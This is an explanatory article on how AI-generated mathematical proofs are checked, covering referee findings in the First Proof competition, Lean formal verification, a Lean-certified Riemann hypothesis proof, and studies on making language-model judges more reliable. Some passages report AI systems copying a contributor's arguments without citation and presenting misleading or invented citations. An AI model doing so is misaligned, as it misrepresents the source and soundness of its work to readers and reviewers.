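Another error, harder to see, was in ChatGPT's answer to a problem that asked whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had difficulty isolating this error. ChatGPT had called this step the key point of its solution, so a reader who trusted the citation would have thought the hardest part was done.

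Some mistakes took no special knowledge to find. The first page of Momus's answer to Guth's problem contained two false inequalities. Doubling all the lengths multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every scale.

The referees judged attribution as well as correctness. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them copied his arguments, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing the paper. The proofs were correct, so they passed with minor revisions, although the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately for the missing attribution.

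### ProofCouncil's critic and the referees

All three harnesses had one chatbot check another's answers before submission, going by the general description of harnesses in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports where ProofCouncil's internal verdicts differed from the referees' grades, so the two can be compared for that harness.

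In ProofCouncil, one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another copy criticises it. The critic normally remembers earlier rounds, but the system replaces it every three rounds. When a critic with a memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic has to accept it too.

The critic made two clear mistakes on the nine problems that ProofCouncil answered. It rejected the answer to the probability problem at every stage, although all three referees considered the mathematics correct and new. It also accepted at least one of the three answers that the referees rejected, which was about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors).

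The matroid proof depended on a claim presented as a known fact. Of the two papers cited for it, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. Schmitt and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 Pro assess the proof again in three stages. Given only the proof, it partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it recommended major revisions. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the claim was unproved.

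In the first stage, the model found a gap but thought it was minor, an error many graders of competition proofs also made. The last stage is weak evidence that the model understood the problem, because models often adopt an expert's conclusion when they see it.

Fresh critics were useful on a problem about von Neumann algebras. They rejected all seven versions of the solution that the critic with a memory accepted. The referees later asked for major revisions.

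Critics of this kind can't easily catch a misread question, because they rely on the same reading as the author. Before the competition, Schmitt and colleagues collected 30 open problems from researchers, and experts gave feedback on 21 of the resulting answers. None of the experts found a claimed solution mathematically false. But two answers solved an easier problem than the researcher meant, and it took someone who knew the intended meaning to notice.

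### How far the referees agreed

The editors' summaries describe several disagreements, but none in which one referee would have passed a solution that another would have failed. On a problem in computability theory, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless and the other wanted minor revisions. On the matroid problem, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution deserved rejection or major revisions. They thought the missing claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but found only ideas for one. A referee of ChatGPT's solution to the von Neumann algebra problem also placed it between rejection and major revisions.

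The referees agreed with each other more than conference committees do on papers. They weren't fully independent, though. They met in person and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so one referee's discovery of an error could have influenced another's grade.

Experts also change their minds. One referee marked a step in the UCLA harness's Möbius band proof as unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The contributors can also be wrong at first. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove a general property of the objects in their problem before looking for a counterexample, which they found immediately.

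The first round gives a reason to be careful with early expert opinions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI, relying on expert feedback, said at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, and later raised this to six. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible holes in at least one of the six. The First Proof team had already tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review.

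### The third round

First Proof (2026) released the results of its third round on 14 October. The human solutions could now be up to 12 pages, and referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5. The base models below come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| System | Main base model | Correct, out of 10 |
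|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because the problems and the scoring changed. Even so, June's failures are a poor guide to what the best systems could do by October.

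Citations were substantially better than before, but the referees considered them adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. Poor citations make even a correct proof harder to verify, because the reader has to track down the sources it relies on.

The negative scores discouraged systems from submitting proofs that were probably wrong. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system should submit only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined to answer five problems and got zero points for each. Three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Astra submitted all ten and got seven right, so the answers Siege chose to submit were no more reliable than Astra's, though the two use different models.

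### How Lean checks a proof

Qualified referees are scarce, and some proofs have none. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his theorems. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. Half a year later, the computer check showed his proof was correct.

A formal proof checker such as Lean doesn't estimate whether an argument is convincing. Every statement in Lean is a type, a precise description of what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. Here is a very short example:

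```lean
theorem modus_ponens (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

The theorem assumes a proof `h` that P implies Q and a proof `p` of P. The proof of Q is `h p`, which applies `h` to `p`. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, looks up `h` to find that it requires a proof of P. The kernel then confirms that `p` is one, works out that `h p` proves Q, and compares Q with the stated conclusion. If `p` proved some other statement, the kernel would reject the theorem.

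Longer proofs consist of many steps like this one, and people usually have other programs, or language models, fill them in. A mistake by those programs can't make an invalid proof pass, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

The flawed proof about the number 12 shows how a proof checker differs from a human reader. The proof relied on the claim that any number divisible by 2 and by 6 is divisible by 12. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, has a theorem that if two numbers with no common factor both divide $m$, then so does their product. To apply it to 2 and 6, the author would have to prove that they have no common factor, which is impossible because both are divisible by 2. The theorem does apply to 3 and 4.

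Lean also deals with invented citations. To use a theorem from a paper, an author must find it proved in Lean's library, prove it in their own code, or declare it as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and ChatGPT's quoted theorem about rectangles would have appeared in that list.

### What a passing check leaves open

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author says it means. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about numbers between 1 and 10 but accidentally assumes that $n$ is less than 1 and greater than 10. No number satisfies both conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about $n$, including a false one.

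Definitions can cause the same problem less visibly. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 is 0. An author who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one intended.

A formal proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. One of ProofCouncil's results concerns a problem by Paul Erdős. Take $n$ positive whole numbers and divide each one by its greatest common divisor with every number in the set, including itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 6}, for example, gives only the four values 1, 2, 3 and 6. Erdős asked for the smallest possible number of different values, $h(n)$. Schmitt and colleagues state that

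$$h(n) \le n^{1/2}\, e^{C\sqrt{\log n}}$$

for some constant $C$. The Lean proof confirms that the exponent of $n$ approaches ½ as $n$ grows, but it doesn't include this sharper bound, which still depends on the prose proof. The word "formalised" next to the result would be true and could still mislead.

In philosophy, the formal part of an argument is often undisputed. Lean could confirm in one line that if Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and everything she believes is true, then Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critics disagreed about whether those premises are purely factual, which the formal version doesn't address.

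A failed check shows only that this particular code doesn't prove the theorem, while a referee may be able to say that the strategy is sound and how long a repair would take.

### Seventeen million lines

These limits matter most for a proof that nobody can read. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude and admits he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments.

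The statement, unlike the proof, is short enough for a person to check. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12$$

Here ζ is the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. A number theorist can check this line and the definition of ζ against a textbook without reading any of the 17 million lines.

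The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement the next day, endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. Mint quotes them as certifying "both the statement and the proof" and having "full confidence" in the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they used two independent comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the statement as Mathlib already defined it, not an easier version of his own.

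Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks of the proof. He compiled all the files and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis wasn't hidden among the assumptions. Two other checkers, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). In another checker, five files reached a step limit and passed once he raised it. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which can help reveal a faulty definition.

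Having several checkers is useful because Lean has had bugs. People have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to appear in more than one of them. One checker, Con-leche, also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof.

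Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed bugs. This is true of the proof's steps, but the programs all check the same formal statement, so running more of them can't detect a mistake in the statement itself. Confidence in the statement comes from people who have read the definitions.

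On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared the draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it after the Lean proof was certified. It is longer than Mochizuki's papers on abc. If the draft is right, it may explain more than the Lean code does, but its readers have to judge every step themselves.

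Certification also didn't depend on trusting Alpöge or his employer, Anthropic, which went public on the stock market that week. Anyone with the files and enough computing power could repeat the checks, and dozens of people recompiled the proof.

Institutional recognition takes longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December it still hadn't decided whether to award the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and said nobody fully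 understands it yet.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and only some of them have formal proofs. For the rest, readers depend on referees or on other models' verdicts. In June, First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take around 1,100 days of expert time, and more if they are longer or harder than First Proof's solutions.

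Someone still needs to read the formal statements in the manuscripts that do have formal proofs. OpenAI had earlier released solutions to ten well-known open problems by a version of Astra. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that having Lean proofs doesn't guarantee that all ten prove what they claim to, though he adds that it looked good so far. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's definition existed before the proof. A new theorem often has no independent definition, and if a model writes both the formal statement and the proof, a specialist has to check that the statement is right.

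## Which procedures make a model's verdict more reliable?

Most technical disputes never reach a proof checker or a panel of referees, so a language model's verdict is often the only one people can get, but they can change how they ask for it. A reference solution or marking scheme helps a lot, but people with an open dispute seldom have one. Most other procedures need only the text of the dispute, and each addresses a different kind of error.

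### Asking again, in both orders

The usual remedy for random variation is to ask the same question several times and take the majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested how many repetitions are enough. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question went against its own majority. The average was 2.9% for the 14 most stable questions and 23.6% for the other 15.

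A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. It took 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the 15 less stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. These figures measure stability, not accuracy, because they compare the judge's verdicts with its own majority. They also include some order effects, since answer order varied randomly between runs.

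Newer judges vary widely in stability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The paper recommends at least five runs. If a judge gives its less common verdict 40% of the time, five runs will all agree only about 9% of the time, so five runs will usually reveal a very unstable case.

Repeating a judgment doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. Suppose a model judges 100 disputes. In 80 of them, each run has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. In the other 20, a professor has endorsed the wrong side, and each run has an 80% chance of being wrong.

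| Wrong verdicts | One run | Majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80 disputes without an endorsement | 16 | about 1 |
| 20 disputes with a misleading endorsement | 16 | almost 20 |
| Total | 32 | about 21 |

Taking the majority verdict of 11 runs removes nearly all the random errors, but it makes the biased verdicts worse, because the majority follows the professor more consistently than a single run does. The user would also see about nine of the 11 runs agree and might take this as evidence that the verdict is right.

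Order bias is easier to deal with because the user can change the order. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, four small open models judged 100 pairs of answers again in the same order, and no verdicts changed. When the order was reversed, each model changed between 19 and 47 of its 100 verdicts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking once in each order and, if the verdicts differ, calling it a tie or asking a person.

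Someone who plans to ask several times anyway can use each order for half the runs without adding any. Varying the wording of the question is also worthwhile, because in *The Coin Flip Judge?* switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. None of these steps helps if the judge makes the same mistake about the argument every time.

### Panels of different models

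A second model may not share the first one's misunderstanding. How much a panel helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, which researchers summarize as an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as $n$ judges if the errors are uncorrelated, and as one judge if they are perfectly correlated.

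Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how many independent judges GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 amount to. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, the correlation between the three models was 0.56, so they counted as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped. Pairs of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

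The table compares accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench and on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Panel | Effective judges (RewardBench) | RewardBench: average member | Majority | Safety: average member | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 of 3 | 92 | 93.3 | 71 | 68.0 |
| Five small open models | 2.8 of 5 | 66 | 70.5 | 65 | 69.0 |
| Six leading and five open models | 3.8 of 11 | 78 | 91.5 | 67 | 71.3 |

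On the safety pairs, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was less accurate than the three models were on average. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models share fewer errors, so a panel that mixes them is equivalent to more independent judges. But on RewardBench the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models, so greater independence doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict.

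Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers were scored against the majority opinion of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

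The best single judge matched or beat Kohli's panel on every dataset, but identifying that judge requires knowing the right answers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, a panel of 21 judge configurations checking data for online shops outperformed every individual judge, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges.

For a single dispute, a second model costs little to consult and is most useful when it disagrees with the first, which is a good reason to look more closely. When at least one of Kohli's models disagreed with the others, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Agreement among three models is only slightly better evidence than one model's verdict. These panels didn't judge philosophical arguments or research proofs, where the correlations between models could be different.

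### Warnings and self-critique

A user who knows which cue might mislead the judge can warn it about that cue. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such warnings with having the judge criticize its own verdict. They tested three cues on 500 pairs of answers each, and always put the cue in the wrong answer. In one pair, the cue was formatting, and the question was how many fruits George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The correct answer, 490, was in plain text. The wrong answer, 290, had headings, typeset formulas and a box around the result.

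The standard prompt already included an instruction to avoid bias. The warning also named the cue and explained why it was irrelevant. For self-critique, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for the named bias, and then decided again. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Cue and judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations: Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
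| Invented citations: gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Invented citations: Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Confident tone: Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Confident tone: gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Confident tone: Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Formatting: Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Formatting: gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Formatting: Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

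Warnings worked best against invented citations, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 errors, while self-critique corrected 28. In one failed self-critique, Claude recognized that a cited paper was fraudulent but decided its verdict wasn't biased, because the answer citing the paper addressed the question more directly. The instructions may have contributed to such failures, since they told the critic to report bias only if the evidence was clear.

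Self-critique did better on formatting, but it takes two more calls to the model. It also works less well if the user can't name the cue. When Claude looked for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on invented citations rose only to 80.8%.

The experiment can't show how much a warning lowers accuracy when there is no bias to correct. The answer with citations was always the worse one, so a judge that always rejected it would have scored 100%, even if it would also reject genuine citations. There are some signs that the warning introduced errors. Claude's score implies that it turned three correct verdicts into wrong ones (394 + 62 − 3 = 453 of 500). On formatting, the warning lowered all three judges' scores by two to four pairs each, which could be chance. The instruction not to defer in the study by Brown and colleagues did clearer harm, because the judge then corrected fewer of its own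 mistakes. A fair test would include pairs in which the better answer has the citations.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton told a model judge to be "extremely harsh, but fair", and the scores it gave fell and spread out more. He had no correct scores to compare them with, so the verdicts may have become harsher without becoming more accurate.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers tried to improve the judge itself by training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on expert ratings of critiques from LMCA. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. The researchers averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which removed random variation between runs.

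The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. The trained model ranked the test critiques better than the untrained one in all five splits. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and received an ordinary prompt three times. On one split, the weighted ranking error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after the normal amount of training, and to 0.053 after four times as much.

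Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher, while the trained model rated none that high.

The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one after the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so it hadn't merely learned to recognize particular wording, such as phrasing that sounds like a chatbot. It may still rely on shortcuts that survive rewriting. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the untrained model in two of the five tests.

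The reported results are for held-out critiques, not held-out topics, so training might improve the judge less on an unfamiliar subject. Training took about 340 expert-rated critiques, and it teaches the model the raters' quirks along with their good judgment. For someone with one dispute to settle, asking a stronger model is easier and has so far worked better.

### Changing what the judge sees

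Removing a cue is different from warning the judge about it because it doesn't rely on the judge to ignore the cue. If a dispute is about a printed derivation, the judge doesn't need to know who wrote it or who is asking. The earlier experiments with names and labels give good reason to remove them, but the evidence that this improves verdicts is mostly indirect. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a randomized trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' names from human referees lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions.

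Hiding authors' names may work less well with language models than with human reviewers. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models given a few candidate authors could identify the author of an anonymous scientific text better than human reviewers could. This doesn't show that a model acting as a judge will guess the author unprompted or let the guess affect its verdict.

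Rewriting both sides in the same neutral style should reduce the influence of tone and formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

The evidence for rewording the prose is weaker. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that rewording answers reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers but didn't eliminate it, because judges could still recognize their own opinions. On LMCA, paraphrasing the critiques barely changed Qwen's ratings, even before training, so rewording may achieve little if both sides already write clearly. None of these studies rewrote both sides of a technical dispute in one style and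 checked the verdicts against experts' verdicts, so the remedy is plausible but untested for such disputes. Whoever does the rewriting may also drop an assumption or accidentally fix a mistake.

Asking a judge to identify the exact step that fails before it gives a score has had mixed results. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, judges that first took notes were much less sensitive to labels, but o3 graded proofs less accurately when it had to list the errors first. The surest benefit is that the user gets a specific claim to check. The user still needs to check it even when the judge has tools to do so, since judges with access to a database still deferred to a false expert note.

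### A dispute worked through

Suppose someone offers this proof:

> If 3 divides $a^2 + b^2$, then 3 divides both $a$ and $b$. Every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. Two such remainders add up to a multiple of 3 only if both are 0, so 3 divides $a^2$ and $b^2$. Therefore 3 divides $a$ and $b$.

A colleague replies: "As any number theorist knows, the last step is definitely wrong. 12 divides 36, which is $6^2$, but 12 doesn't divide 6." The user could proceed as follows.

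1. Delete "as any number theorist knows" and "definitely", and leave out who wrote what. Compare the edited text with the original to make sure that no assumption is missing.
2. In a new conversation, ask which step the objection attacks and for a case in which that step fails. Only then ask the model to choose between "the last step follows" and "the last step doesn't follow".
3. Do this in six separate conversations, and swap the two options in three of them. Six is a compromise between cost and the 11 runs that *The Coin Flip Judge?* needed on average. If the verdicts are split, treat the question as unsettled.
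4. Put the same question to a model from another company.

The user doesn't need to warn the judge here, because the cues are gone. If the objection depended on a theorem the colleague had cited, the user would have to leave the citation in, look up the theorem and warn the judge that a citation alone proves nothing.

Now suppose that the first model says the last step doesn't follow in five of the six conversations, each time citing 36 and 12, and the second model agrees. The user should still check three things by hand:

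- Is the example true? Yes, 36 is 3 times 12, and 6 isn't a multiple of 12.
- Does the proof depend on the rule that the example refutes? No, the example refutes the rule for 12, and the proof uses it only for 3.
- Can the rule fail for 3? A number that isn't divisible by 3 has the form $3k+1$ or $3k+2$. The squares are $9k^2+6k+1$ and $9k^2+12k+4$, which both leave a remainder of 1. So if 3 divides a square, it also divides the number itself.

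Both models were therefore wrong. The step the colleague found is correct, but it needed a sentence of justification. The user can add that sentence and ask again, and a model that still rejects the proof will have to object to a different step. There is little left to dispute, because the same calculation shows that squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and of the possible sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1, only the first is a multiple of 3.
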